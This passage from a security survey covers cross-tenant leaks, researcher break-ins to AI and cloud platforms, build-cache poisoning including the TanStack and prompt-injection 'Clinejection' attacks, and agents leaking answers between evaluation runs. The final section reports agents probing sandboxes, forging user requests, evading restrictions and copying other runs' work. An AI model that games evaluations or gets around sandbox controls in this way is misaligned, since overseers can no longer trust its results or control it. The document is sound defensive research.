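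### Defences and pooled accounts

Gu and colleagues consider a separate cache for each user the complete defence against leaks between users. They expect it to retain much of the speed, since different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. They also describe delaying replies that use the cache so that they take as long as cache misses. Users lose the faster replies, but the provider still does less computing. Wu and colleagues suggest changing the queue so that a request moves forward only if it matches several more tokens than other requests. If an attacker has ten candidates for each token, requiring three tokens at once raises the number of combinations from 10 to 1,000.

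A defence called SafeKV shares only part of the cache, according to a summary in the vulnerability database of Promptfoo, which makes security tests for AI applications. SafeKV labels each entry safe or sensitive when the service creates it, partly by searching for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. That search would miss an unannounced merger described in ordinary words.

Separate caches protect users from each other only if the provider can tell the users apart. Promptfoo also summarises *KeyPooling*, a study of gateways that pass requests from many customers to a model provider. If a gateway sends every request through one account, the provider treats the customers as a single organisation and lets them share a cache. *KeyPooling* observed cache reuse between customers in five deliberately pooled gateway configurations, which shows that the problem can occur but not how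 common it is. The research workloads that shared one Artifactory credential at OpenAI were in a similar position.

### Four agent frameworks

Leaks between users are easier to produce when one agent serves several people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source frameworks for personal agents, which can use a person's files, messages and online accounts. OpenClaw is the most popular of the four. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

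In the main test of separation, one user gave the agent a secret and another user asked for it. The researchers ran each framework in a virtual machine and restored it to the same clean state before every test. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. With Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, the second user obtained the secret from all four frameworks. On every framework except Nanobot, one user could also alter another's stored secret and find out who else had communicated with the agent.

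Stronger models refused more often, but not consistently. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the test on IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused until they reworded the request. GPT-5.5 looked up the secret but returned only a redacted version, although the attack succeeded with GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw.

The agent could read all its users' sessions and used that access for whoever asked, like the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy. This did not involve cache timing. NemoClaw's sandbox blocked several attacks on the host machine but did not separate the two users from each other. Pirch and colleagues call for a separate session and workspace for each user, which the frameworks did not enforce.

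The test counted a leak if at least one of three attempts succeeded, so it shows that the leaks are possible but not how often they occur. It also used default or recommended settings and a single messaging service for each framework. An expert might configure the agents more safely, although the researchers argue that ordinary users should not have to.

### From prompts to packages

None of these experiments timed a package or image cache. The web proxy that Bansal and colleagues tested comes closest, since it also fetches public files for many users and keeps copies. A package cache differs from the systems tested in ways that can help or hinder an observer.

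Package names are usually less secret than prompts. An observer who learns that somebody installed a popular library gains little, because they could have guessed it. If a package has a 99 per cent chance of being in the cache, checking for it yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a package that is equally likely to be present or absent. Finding a rare library reveals more, and might show which task another run is working on or which approach it is using.

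Package names are also easier to guess than prompts, because public registries list them and no comparable list of prompts exists. At 300 requests per second, an observer could check 500,000 package versions in about 28 minutes if the server kept up, although every miss would trigger a download on a cache that fills on demand. But a package request has to match the whole name, so an observer cannot work out an unknown name piece by piece, the way Wu and colleagues worked out prompts.

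Prompt caches soon delete old entries to free memory, so a hit indicates recent activity. Artifactory keeps packages indefinitely by default, so a hit there may reflect activity from months ago. This gives an observer longer to look but less information about when the package arrived. Neither kind of hit identifies who made the request.

The delay is probably easier to detect with packages, because a package miss sends the server to a public source over the internet, whereas a prompt-cache hit only saves some computation. In earlier timing research, 1,000 measurements were enough to distinguish differences of 200 nanoseconds on a local network and 30 microseconds over the internet. An observer of a package cache cannot average repeated measurements like this, since the first request may store the file and make every later one a hit. A single slow reply might equally come from a busy server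 or a slow registry. Operators such as DeepSeek also run several package mirrors behind one address. If each mirror kept its own store, a request could reach one that lacked a file another had. Gu and colleagues suspected something similar with the embedding services.

An agent with read-only access to a cache that others fill would learn whether a package is cached from whether its request succeeds, without having to time the response. Network traffic doesn't make the result less accurate, and because a failed request doesn't store the package, the agent can repeat it later to check for changes.

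## Security researchers' break-ins to multi-tenant AI and code platforms

Some security researchers have broken into the servers that customers of commercial platforms share, so they did not have to infer other customers' activity from response times. They signed up as ordinary customers, looked for a way out of their own workload, and told the provider what they found.

Several of these routes led to an internal container registry, which stores container images, the packaged files a platform uses to start containers. An intruder who can write to a registry can change the software other customers run, with much the same effect as cache poisoning.

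### SAP AI Core

SAP, a German maker of business software, lets customers train and run models on a service called AI Core. *SAPwned*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an attack that started from a SAP customer account with basic permission to create AI projects. Training jobs can contain any code the customer chooses, so the researchers didn't need to exploit a flaw to run their own. Their job ran on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. A proxy beside the job blocked most of its network traffic, and another check rejected dangerous settings, such as running as the administrator.

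The check missed two settings. One let the job read the proxy's access token, and the other let it run as the proxy's own user, whose traffic was exempt from the network rules. The job could then reach SAP's internal network, where several services required no password.

Six file shares held code and training data in folders labelled by customer. A logging service revealed cloud credentials for its store of logs, which included logs from customers' jobs. The worst exposure came from a deployment service that installed software on the cluster. The researchers used it to obtain read and write credentials for SAP's internal container registry and Artifactory server. An attacker could have used these to extract or alter SAP's internal images and builds.

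The deployment service also accepted new software from anyone who could reach it, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. They could then read the credentials that customers had stored so that AI Core could fetch their data from other clouds, which they demonstrated with credentials from their own account. They also found a key that gave access to read and change SAP's images on Google's container registry.

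The researchers listed files in customers' folders, and file names alone can reveal what a customer is working on. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised, which is true only if "compromised" means something worse than seeing file names.

SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant credentials on 16 February 2024, three weeks after the report. Twelve days later the researchers got around the patch with two new flaws. SecurityWeek counts five flaws, and both it and the researchers date the complete fix to 15 May. Wiz argues that passwords and similar protections on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

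SAP's network rules were supposed to block customers' jobs from reaching its internal services, whereas OpenAI's agents were allowed to use Artifactory. The SAP case is therefore weak evidence of what tenants can do with ordinary access to a package service, but it shows how much an internal repository can expose when its operator relies on network rules to keep tenants out.

### Hugging Face

Wiz found two routes into Hugging Face's infrastructure in 2024, one through a hosted model and the other through a hosted application. Any user could upload a model and have Hugging Face run it. Many models came as Python pickle files, which can execute code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned these files and marked the ones it considered dangerous, but still ran them.

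The researchers uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an older language model, which ran their code in a container on a Kubernetes cluster. A common insecure default let the container assume the identity of the machine it ran on. They could then list the cluster's containers and obtain secrets that would have helped them move further into the cluster. They say they could have reached other customers' private models, but do not describe opening any.

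The second route began with Spaces, a service that hosts customers' applications. A customer supplies instructions for building a container image, and Hugging Face builds the image and runs it. The running application was well isolated, but the build took place in a different environment and sent its finished image to a registry shared with other customers. The registry did not limit each build to its own images, so the researchers could download or overwrite every image in it.

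A build needs write permission to store its result, and an installation through Artifactory can need it too. But in Spaces the customer also supplied the content being written, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with their own program. The researchers reported that this was possible but did not say that they had replaced anything.

Hugging Face says it resolved all issues related to the exploit and significantly segmented the areas where models run. It kept accepting pickle files because many people still used them, but it added warnings and promoted a safer format called Safetensors. Wiz recommended requiring a login for the registry, even from internal users, and limiting who could reach it. Neither company says whether the researchers saw customers' data. Hugging Face had recently started using Wiz's security products, and both companies describe the work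 as a partnership in their posts, so Hugging Face's post is not an independent check on Wiz's findings.

### Replicate's request queue

Replicate, which also runs models for customers, had a comparable problem with its queue of customers' requests and results. In Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, researchers uploaded a model containing their own code. Its container had no credentials for the cluster and no easy way onto the host machine, but it shared a network with a trusted helper process that Replicate calls "director". The helper had an open, unencrypted connection to the queue.

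The queue required a password, which the researchers never found. They inserted commands into the helper's existing connection instead. The queue accepted the commands because the helper had already logged in, and the helper's permissions covered requests from many customers.

Each request in the queue included the prompt, some information about the user and an address for progress notifications. The researchers changed that address in a request from their own second account rather than a stranger's. They received the prompt and the model's output, and showed that they could alter the output. This is stronger evidence than a list of permissions because they read and changed data across an account boundary.

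According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the company knew it needed to encrypt the helper's traffic but thought network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the model and the helper shared a network. On 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after the first report, it removed the network privileges that the attack needed. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from the models. Replicate reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

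A container can also fail as a barrier because of flaws in software the platform did not write. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's container software and a malicious container that escaped to its host machine at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, and the researchers worked with Replicate and DigitalOcean on their fixes. The researchers advise against relying on containers alone and recommend barriers based on virtual machines, which DeepSeek's platform already uses.

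### Two database services

Two earlier cases involve managed databases, which a cloud company runs for its customers, rather than AI. In both, researchers got from a customer's database to the systems that supplied the service's software.

Wiz's *#BrokenSesame* describes two PostgreSQL database services at Alibaba Cloud. The researchers ran code on their own databases, escaped from the containers and found other customers' databases on the same infrastructure. They also found the credentials that the machines used to download container images. These credentials also allowed uploads, and both services used the same image repository, so an intruder in one service could have replaced the other's images.

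Alibaba limited the credentials to downloads and reduced what each machine could do in the cluster. It deployed the last fixes in April 2023, four months after the report. According to Wiz, Alibaba noticed the research while it was under way and traced all the relevant activity in its logs to the researchers. Those logs are better evidence that nobody else got in than an assurance alone would be. Alibaba Cloud's *Statement on the Vulnerability of a PostgreSQL Open Source Plug-in* (2023) confirms that the company detected the tests and fixed the affected products, and says that nobody exploited the flaw in practice. It attributes the problem to a database plug-in and does not mention the image repository.

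IBM Cloud had set the permissions on its container registry more carefully. In Wiz's *Hell's Keychain* (2022), researchers started from a customer's PostgreSQL database and obtained a registry key described as read-write. The registry rejected their attempt to upload an image, but with the key they could download hundreds of images belonging to IBM's managed database services.

Some of those images contained a record of the commands that had built them, including passwords for an internal repository of software components. The researchers' database could also connect to IBM's build servers, although it had no need to. They logged in and created a few files in the repositories that supplied the PostgreSQL image. This showed that, although the registry's refusal had protected the finished images, the researchers could have overwritten packages that IBM would later install on every PostgreSQL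 database.

IBM's security team noticed the work one day after it began and asked the researchers to stop, then let them continue in July. It had fixed all the reported problems by 3 September 2022. IBM said it had no indication that anyone else had exploited its systems.

### Google's Vertex AI

Researchers reported in 2026 that they had gained access to a provider's restricted images, but not to other customers. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Vertex AI, the Google service on which customers build and run AI agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that exposed the credentials of its "service agent", which is an account that Google manages so that its service can access resources, not an AI system.

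By default, the account could read everything in the cloud storage of the customer's own project and download container images from Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. The researchers could also list images they had not known about. Other files revealed the names of Google's internal projects and storage areas, although Google's permissions stopped the researchers from opening one of the restricted areas.

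Unit 42 asked whether an attacker could change the images that other customers' agents use. Google answered that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering production images. Google's statement is the only evidence given for this, but if it is correct, the stolen credentials exposed Google's code without letting an attacker tamper with other customers' images. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs.

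Shparaga and Hasson had already reported in *Double Agent* (January 2026) that default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let users with few privileges take on the roles of service agents. This raises a user's privileges but does not by itself give one customer access to another.

### Credentials that cover the whole service

In most of these cases, the researchers obtained access that the provider had granted to its own software. Such software often does the same job for every customer, and a single credential covering all customers is easy to manage. But if that credential leaks to one customer's workload, the server that accepts it cannot determine which customer a request is for.

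| Platform | Right the researchers obtained | What it covered | What they report doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core | Credentials held by the deployment service | Internal images and builds | Obtained the credentials; listed customers' files by another route |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Access to the registry from a build | Every image in the registry | Found that they could download and overwrite images |
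| Replicate | The helper's logged-in connection | Requests from many customers | Read and altered a request from their own second account |
| Alibaba Cloud | Credentials for downloading images, which also allowed uploads | Images of two database services | Tested the permissions |
| IBM Cloud | Credentials for a component repository | Packages for every PostgreSQL database | Created test files |
| Vertex AI | A Google-managed account | Restricted Google images, for reading | Downloaded images |

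A credential can cover too many customers or allow too many operations. Alibaba's fix limited the operations, letting machines download images but not replace them. IBM's registry already had that restriction, but its images contained passwords, so read access eventually led to write access somewhere else.

At Replicate, a connection limited to one customer would have shown the researchers only their own requests. A separate account is not enough by itself. In Vertex AI, Google creates a service agent for each project, but it gave that account access to repositories belonging to the whole service.

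Better credentials would not have fixed everything, because SAP's file shares did not require any.

### Forks on GitHub

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, stores repositories in a way that means customers can reach each other's data without stolen credentials. Each repository has an owner and may be public or private, so it looks like a separate tenant's space. Developers often start work by making a fork, their own copy of somebody else's repository. GitHub connects the original and its forks in a "fork network" that shares stored data. Dylan Ayrey, chief executive of the security company Truffle Security, told IT Brew that users are likely to assume a fork is completely separate (*Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever*, 2024).

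Each saved change, called a commit, has a hash calculated from its contents. The hash works like a cache key and does not include the repository owner's name. When somebody deletes a fork, GitHub removes the references to its commits from the normal interface, but the data stays in the shared store. BeyondMachines' *GitHub deleted data is not really deleted* explains that anyone who knows a commit's hash can still open the commit.

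Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, a Truffle Security post, reports that one fork can access sensitive data from another. He calls this problem a Cross Fork Object Reference and says it affects deleted forks, deleted repositories and even private repositories.

GitHub does not consider this a flaw. Leon acknowledges that the company knows about the behaviour and designed the system that way, and GitHub confirmed to TechTarget that it is normal for the platform (*Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed 'forever'*). The disagreement is about which repositories a host treats as separate from each other. GitHub stores a fork network as one unit, but Truffle Security argues, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that the average user sees the division between private and public repositories as a security boundary.

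Even if GitHub's software works as intended, users may be unsafe if they rely on a boundary GitHub did not intend. The Stack reports that Truffle Security claims to have found 40 access keys belonging to an unnamed AI company in a deleted fork. Deleting the fork did not make those keys secret again, so the company would have to cancel them.

A commit hash works somewhat like the capabilities Hardy proposed, because it identifies the data and is enough to obtain it. But the owner of a deleted fork cannot withdraw the hash, and outsiders can find it. Truffle Security's open-source scanner, TruffleHog, can now discover these commits. If an operator gives each agent run its own fork on GitHub, deleting the fork afterwards may not erase what the agent committed.

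### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Researchers are much more likely to publish a successful break-in than a failed one, so these cases show that break-ins are possible but not how common vulnerable platforms are. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year of research in which Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Even if Wiz had chosen the three at random, as few as about 37 per cent of providers might be vulnerable, because at that rate three random picks would all be vulnerable 5 per cent of the time. Nothing suggests the choice was random. Wiz also says it reviewed several leading AI services, but doesn't say how many it failed to break into.

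The cases are also not independent. The write-ups on SAP, Hugging Face, Alibaba and IBM share four authors. In the Hugging Face case, Wiz describes following a "playbook" that the team had built up in earlier work, covering common mistakes in Amazon's version of Kubernetes. Registries and leaked credentials therefore recur partly because this team tends to look there. Wiz also sells cloud security products, which gives it a commercial reason to present the problem as widespread.

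Public records do not provide a better count. Flaws in ordinary software usually receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, but Wiz points out that flaws in cloud services typically do not. The researchers therefore helped start a separate database of cloud flaws, though it too can include only flaws that somebody has found and disclosed.

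## Poisoned caches in build systems and package proxies

At Alibaba Cloud and IBM Cloud, researchers could threaten other customers' software only after they found credentials inside the service. Cache poisoning can pose the same threat through access the operator granted on purpose. An untrusted job writes the wrong content to a shared cache, and a trusted job later fetches it during its normal work.

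An untrusted job can pass a poisoned cache entry to a trusted job only if both can compute the same cache key, the untrusted job can write under that key, and the trusted job accepts the result without checking it against anything outside the cache. Caches normally meet these conditions. Jobs share keys so that one can reuse another's work, a cache that fills on demand has to let its users add to it, and repeating the work to check it would waste the time the cache was meant to save.

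Poisoned content runs with the permissions of the job that fetches it. A job that tests a stranger's code may hold no passwords, while the job that releases a program can publish it to every user. An attacker who controls only the test job can use the cache to get into the release job.

### Package proxies

GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* examines three products that store and distribute Java libraries: JFrog's Artifactory, Sonatype's Nexus and the open-source Reposilite. All three can cache packages from public sources. Michael Stepankin, who did the research for GitHub's Security Lab, gives two reasons why this is risky. Even an anonymous user can publish a file on a public source and then make a company's server fetch and keep it. The server may also unpack the file, read its description, scan it for malware and show its contents to administrators, so an attacker can use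 the file to attack the server itself.

Nexus 2 and Reposilite served package contents from the same web address as their administration pages. If an administrator opened a package that contained a script, the script could act with the administrator's rights and change other packages. Reposilite also did not confine unpacked files to their intended directory, so a malicious archive could overwrite other packages on the server.

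A more serious flaw in Nexus 2 let an attacker run code on the server by altering its internal records about a file. This normally required an account with permission to upload, but an attacker who could publish to one of the server's public sources didn't need an account.

### The Artifactory flaw CVE-2024-6915

Users who install packages through Artifactory normally choose only a package's name, and the public source supplies the content. Stepankin found a flaw, CVE-2024-6915, that let them choose the name and content separately.

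The flaw belongs to a class he calls name confusion. Artifactory and some public sources interpreted certain addresses differently, so Artifactory treated a request as being for one file while the source returned another. Artifactory then saved the returned file under the name of the first. A user could publish a malicious package on the public source under any name and have Artifactory store it under the name of a popular one. Everyone who later requested the popular package from that Artifactory server would receive the malicious one.

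This attack worked only with some sources. In Stepankin's tests, npm, the Docker registry and Apache's repository read addresses in the way the flaw required, but Maven Central, PyPI and RubyGems did not. A server that fetched only from PyPI, for example, would not have been vulnerable to it.

For his demonstration, Stepankin used two small npm packages, one that tests whether a number is even and one that tests whether it is odd. He stored the odd package's description under the even package's name. The npm client warned that the names did not match, but it still downloaded and ran the wrong package because it is designed to trust the server.

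stack.watch's *JFrog Artifactory Cache Poisoning via Improper Input Validation* (2024) lists the flaw as needing network access but no account and no action by a victim. The workaround in BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* suggests which permission mattered. Administrators who could not install the fix at once were to turn off anonymous access, or at least take the Deploy/Cache permission for remote repositories away from anonymous users. AI agents that install new packages hold the same permission, so on an unpatched server with a susceptible source, any of them could probably have poisoned the cache.

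According to GitHub Security Lab (2024), JFrog received the report on 29 July 2024 and had fixed the flaw in version 7.90.6 by 5 August. JFrog also fixed it in seven older release lines. Only servers with at least one proxy repository were vulnerable.

GCVE's *JFrog Artifactory Cache Poisoning* (2024) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that records no exploitation of the flaw. CISA made the assessment on 6 August, one day after JFrog published the flaw, so it is little evidence of whether anyone exploited it later. In 2026, OpenAI's agents achieved a result similar to what the flaw allows when they got Artifactory to store their content under the name of a trusted container image.

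### GitHub Actions

Software projects also cache files while they build their own programs. The GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. One workflow might test a pull request (a proposed change), and another might publish a new release. Each job usually starts on a fresh machine, so projects cache their dependencies to avoid downloading them every time.

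*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) examined how GitHub's build cache separates jobs. The key for a cache entry typically includes a hash of the project's lockfile, which lists the exact package versions the project uses. But the job computes the key, and GitHub's server accepted whatever key the job sent. The server separated jobs only by branch, a parallel version of the code. A branch can read entries from the branch it came from, but not from its siblings.

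Cache entries on the main branch are therefore the most widely shared. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that workflows share caches by branch or tag, not by workflow or job identity. A test job and a release job that both run in the context of the main branch use the same cache, even when the jobs have very different permissions.

A stranger's pull request normally gets its own cache scope. But some workflows that respond to pull requests run in the context of the main branch, for example to add labels or comments. A few also build or test the proposed code there, which lets a stranger's code write to the main branch's cache. Maintainers often thought they had made this safe by giving the job a read-only access token and no passwords, but the cache used a separate token, so the restriction didn't prevent writing to the cache.

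Two other properties made the problem worse. A job could not overwrite an existing entry, but the cache deleted old entries when it exceeded 10 gigabytes, so a job could force them out by adding new ones. When a job restored an entry, the software unpacked the whole archive without checking that it held only the files the job had asked for. An entry meant to hold downloaded libraries could therefore replace the project's build instructions.

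Khan tested this on Angular, Google's framework for building websites. Google could not reproduce the problem in a copy of the repository and gave him permission to try it on the real one. On 9 March 2024, his cache entries took effect and a scheduled workflow ran his code. The entries also broke all of Angular's automated builds, because he had based his replacement file on an outdated version of the original. He told the developers how to remove the entries. Google paid him $1,000, reasoning that the flaw affected only Angular's documentation websites.

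He found similar weaknesses in other projects, including MDN (Mozilla's documentation for web developers) and the Ethereum client Besu, where an attacker could have published altered container images. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (Khan, 2026) describes another weakness in Angular. The vulnerable workflow again had a read-only token and no passwords, and it looked harmless until Khan considered the cache.

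GitHub told Khan in 2024 that the cache token issue he had reported was not a significant security risk. The token stayed valid for six hours, even after the job had finished, but GitHub argued that anyone who had stolen it could already exploit it. Khan thought the extra time made an attack more likely to succeed and less likely to attract attention. By January 2025, jobs could no longer write to the cache after they ended.

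### A race for the same entry

Some build tools cache finished results as well as dependencies. Nx, a build tool for large code repositories, uses a hash of a program's source files and other inputs as the cache key. If a result exists under that key, Nx downloads it and skips the build.

Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes CVE-2025-36852, a flaw affecting teams that keep the build cache in their own cloud storage and let both pull request and main branch builds write to it. If a build of each starts from identical source files, they compute the same cache key, and whichever finishes first supplies the result for both.

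The timeline below gives an example in which the main branch's build has to complete some checks first.

| Minute | Untrusted build | Trusted build | Shared entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts with the same source files | Starts its checks | Empty |
| 1 | Saves an altered program | Still checking | Altered program |
| 5 | Finished | Finds the entry and skips its own build | Altered program |
| 6 | Finished | Releases the altered program | Altered program |

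The untrusted build can produce a different program from the same source files because its author controls the machine that runs the build tool. The hash covers the tool's input files but not what the tool does with them. Encryption doesn't help either, since the program is already malicious when Nx encrypts and uploads it.

Nx lists access control among the protections that do not address the problem. This is true only of rules that do no more than decide who may use the storage, because the untrusted build is an authorised user. Nx later recommends separating cache access by trust level and giving untrusted builds read-only access at most. The company sells a hosted cache that competes with the self-hosted ones it criticises, but anyone can check its argument from the order of events. Nx demonstrates a weakness but does not report an attack that used it.

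A cache can also pass files between jobs from different projects. Depot runs a cache for GitHub Actions. According to Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025), any repository in an organisation could previously read an entry that another had saved under the same key, so a private repository might have received files from a public one. Depot ended this in September 2025 by giving each repository a separate scope.

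### Attacks on TanStack, Ultralytics and Cline

Real attackers have also poisoned build caches. On 11 May 2026, one of them published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 of these versions in six minutes.

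In its own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, the project traces them to a workflow that measured how pull requests changed package size. The workflow ran outside contributors' code in the context of the main branch. Its author had recognised the danger and ran that code in a separate job with read-only permissions, but those permissions did not cover the cache.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
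|---|---|
| 11:11 | The size workflow runs code from the attacker's pull request |
| 11:29 | The cache saves a poisoned set of packages under the key that the release workflow will use |
| 19:15 | A maintainer approves an unrelated change, which starts the release workflow |
| 19:20 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:26 | The second set appears after another release run |
| about 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

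GitHub gives TanStack's release workflow a short-lived credential that npm accepts as proof of who is publishing. The poisoned files ran inside that workflow, took the credential from memory and published the packages themselves, so the attacker never had to steal a maintainer's npm password or token. The malicious code also made the tests fail, which stopped the workflow's normal publishing step from running. TanStack considers the test failures lucky, since a quieter attack might have gone unnoticed for hours.

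The attacker needed three weaknesses: cache poisoning, a workflow that ran strangers' code with access to the main branch's cache, and a release credential that malware could read from memory. When TanStack published its account on the day of the attack, it had not yet confirmed from the logs that the size workflow had called the cache component, but its records did include the poisoned entry, with its time, key and size (1.1 gigabytes).

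The attacker published two malicious versions of each of the 42 packages. The malicious versions of the package that manages browsing history were 1.161.9 and 1.161.12, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists 1.161.13 as the first fixed version. The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. It also looked for other packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. Part of the malicious code came from a commit in the attacker's fork, and GitHub served that commit through an address that named TanStack's repository. Two years earlier, Truffle Security had warned about this kind of sharing between forks.

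TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions and planned to ask npm. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) notes that one affected package has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. That figure does not measure the number of victims, since many projects stay on an older version until somebody updates them. Snyk also reports that the infection spread within hours to packages from the AI company Mistral AI, the automation company UiPath and dozens of other maintainers.

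Independent sources confirm the damage. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached it on the same day. The security company Mandiant investigated and found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321* reproduces an entry for TanStack from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Attackers had used the technique before. In December 2024, an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for computer vision, used a poisoned build cache. In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, involved an AI agent that the project used to handle issues, the reports and questions that anyone can post on a public GitHub repository. The agent shared a cache with the release process.

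Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* cites the Cline case, known as "Clinejection", as a real example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads and the model follows them. This adds a step at the start of the chain. At TanStack, the attacker had to find a workflow that ran a stranger's code. When an agent that can run commands reads public issues, a stranger may only have to write a message that persuades the agent to run the code. If the agent's job can write to the release cache, the message can affect what users install.

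### What GitHub changed

On 26 June, about six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that some workflows could no longer write to the main branch's cache. The restriction applies to workflows that would use the main branch's shared cache and that people other than the project's collaborators can trigger. These workflows can still restore entries, but if one tries to save an entry, the service logs a warning and the job continues without saving.

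Eight days earlier, GitHub had changed the component that copies a repository's code to the build machine. By default, version 7 blocks common ways of fetching a stranger's unreviewed code into a workflow that has the main branch's privileges (GitHub, 2026). The newsletter Main Branch reports that GitHub extended this default to older supported versions on 20 July. Projects that had pinned the component to one exact copy had to upgrade it themselves to get the change.

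Together, the two changes block the route that the TanStack attacker used. The cache rule should also cover an agent that starts whenever a member of the public posts an issue. But GitHub sets cache access based on the event that started the workflow, regardless of what the workflow reads. Scheduled workflows keep full access, so an agent that runs every hour to read new issues could still write to the cache. A malicious dependency could also write to it in any workflow that starts when a maintainer updates the main branch.

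The cache rule also does not prevent outsiders from reading cached data. GitHub warns that a pull request from a fork can restore entries with sensitive contents, and tells projects never to store secrets in a cache.

### What a content hash can detect

Suppose a client receives a file f and expects the hash e. It calculates the file's actual hash, H(f), and accepts the file only if

H(f) = e.

With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches the expected hash. Comparing hashes is therefore very good at detecting altered content, as long as the attacker cannot also change the expected hash. If the client gets both the file and its expected hash from the cache, an attacker who controls the cache can replace both. Stepankin notes that altered checksums in Artifactory would defeat the client's check in this way.

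| Source of the expected value | What the check detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The cache itself | Accidental damage | A replaced file with a replaced hash |
| A lockfile kept outside the cache | Any change since somebody recorded the hash | A package that was already malicious then |
| A hash of the build's inputs, used as the key | Different source files | A different result from the same source files |
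| A signed record of the build | Changes made after the build | Poisoned files that entered during the build |

A lockfile often records each package's hash as well as its version. In the TanStack attack, a lockfile from before 11 May would have kept a project on an older, harmless version. A developer who updated the lockfile in the minutes after the attack could have recorded the hash of a malicious version, and that version would then have passed every later check because it matched the recorded hash.

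TanStack's cache key contained a hash of its lockfile, which identified the packages the release workflow needed but did not verify what was stored under the key. The attacker's job could calculate the same key and save something else under it.

Khan used a small program to demonstrate the weakness of signed build records. The source code should have printed "Hello, World!", and a valid signature linked the program to that code and to the workflow that built it. The program printed something else because the workflow had restored a poisoned cache entry during the build. The signature accurately recorded the program's origin but did not cover the contents of the cache.

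Finished programs are harder to check than packages because nobody knows the correct hash before the first build. A second build on a separate machine without the cache can supply that hash, but only if the same source files always produce exactly the same program. Y-Security and Nx both recommend a simpler measure: building releases without a cache. Releases then take longer to build, but an untrusted job can no longer affect them through cached files.

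AI agents often can't use a lockfile, because they install libraries that nobody planned for. An agent that gets the expected hash from the same cache as the library has no independent check. An operator can provide one by keeping a list of approved packages and their hashes where no agent can change it.

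## Answers leaking between AI training and evaluation runs

A shared cache or repository may already hold the answer to a test that an AI agent is taking. If the agent copies it, the grading software records a success that is poor evidence of what the agent can do. Operators and researchers have seen agents look for answers in leftover files, package services, other agents' work and public websites.

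### DeepSeek's agents

Huang and colleagues report that agents on DeepSeek's platform searched their sandboxes for leftover answers. They looked through files that the platform manages, including the logs of the component that executes their commands, and tried to forge requests from the user. After DeepSeek restricted access to such files, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down.

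Agents also looked outside their sandboxes, scanning the network for reachable mirrors and retrieving code hosted on GitHub through Go module proxies, which cache packages for the Go programming language. Programming tasks often start from an old version of a real project, so the solution may already be public. Agents installed newer releases of packages to look for the feature they were supposed to write.

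Installing a newer release does not require a software flaw or another tenant's help, and DeepSeek's network rules do not prevent it if the task is allowed to use that package service.

Huang and colleagues do not report how many of these incidents occurred or how many tasks they affected. They also do not say whether agents found any answers in the platform's files, or whether any leftover data came from other runs. It could also have come from the agents that build DeepSeek's task environments, although DeepSeek deletes leftover data before it saves an environment. Their experiments measure speed and memory use but not how well the access controls work. They conclude that checking an agent's final output cannot reliably establish whether it solved the task as intended.

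### Work left by earlier runs

Smaller studies have clearer cases of one run using another's work. During early testing of *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, the coding agent Claude Code found five directories from earlier runs. It copied about six megabytes of finished calculations, which let it skip work that other agents had done from scratch. The researchers fixed the problem before the final runs.

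*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read another agent's unfinished solution through a database of code versions that their two runs shared. It also describes two near misses in which agents, without being asked, wrote memory notes addressed to "future runs". It recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the code with no history, and checking the agent's memory, settings and account for information from other runs. A resource matrix limited to the package cache would miss these channels.

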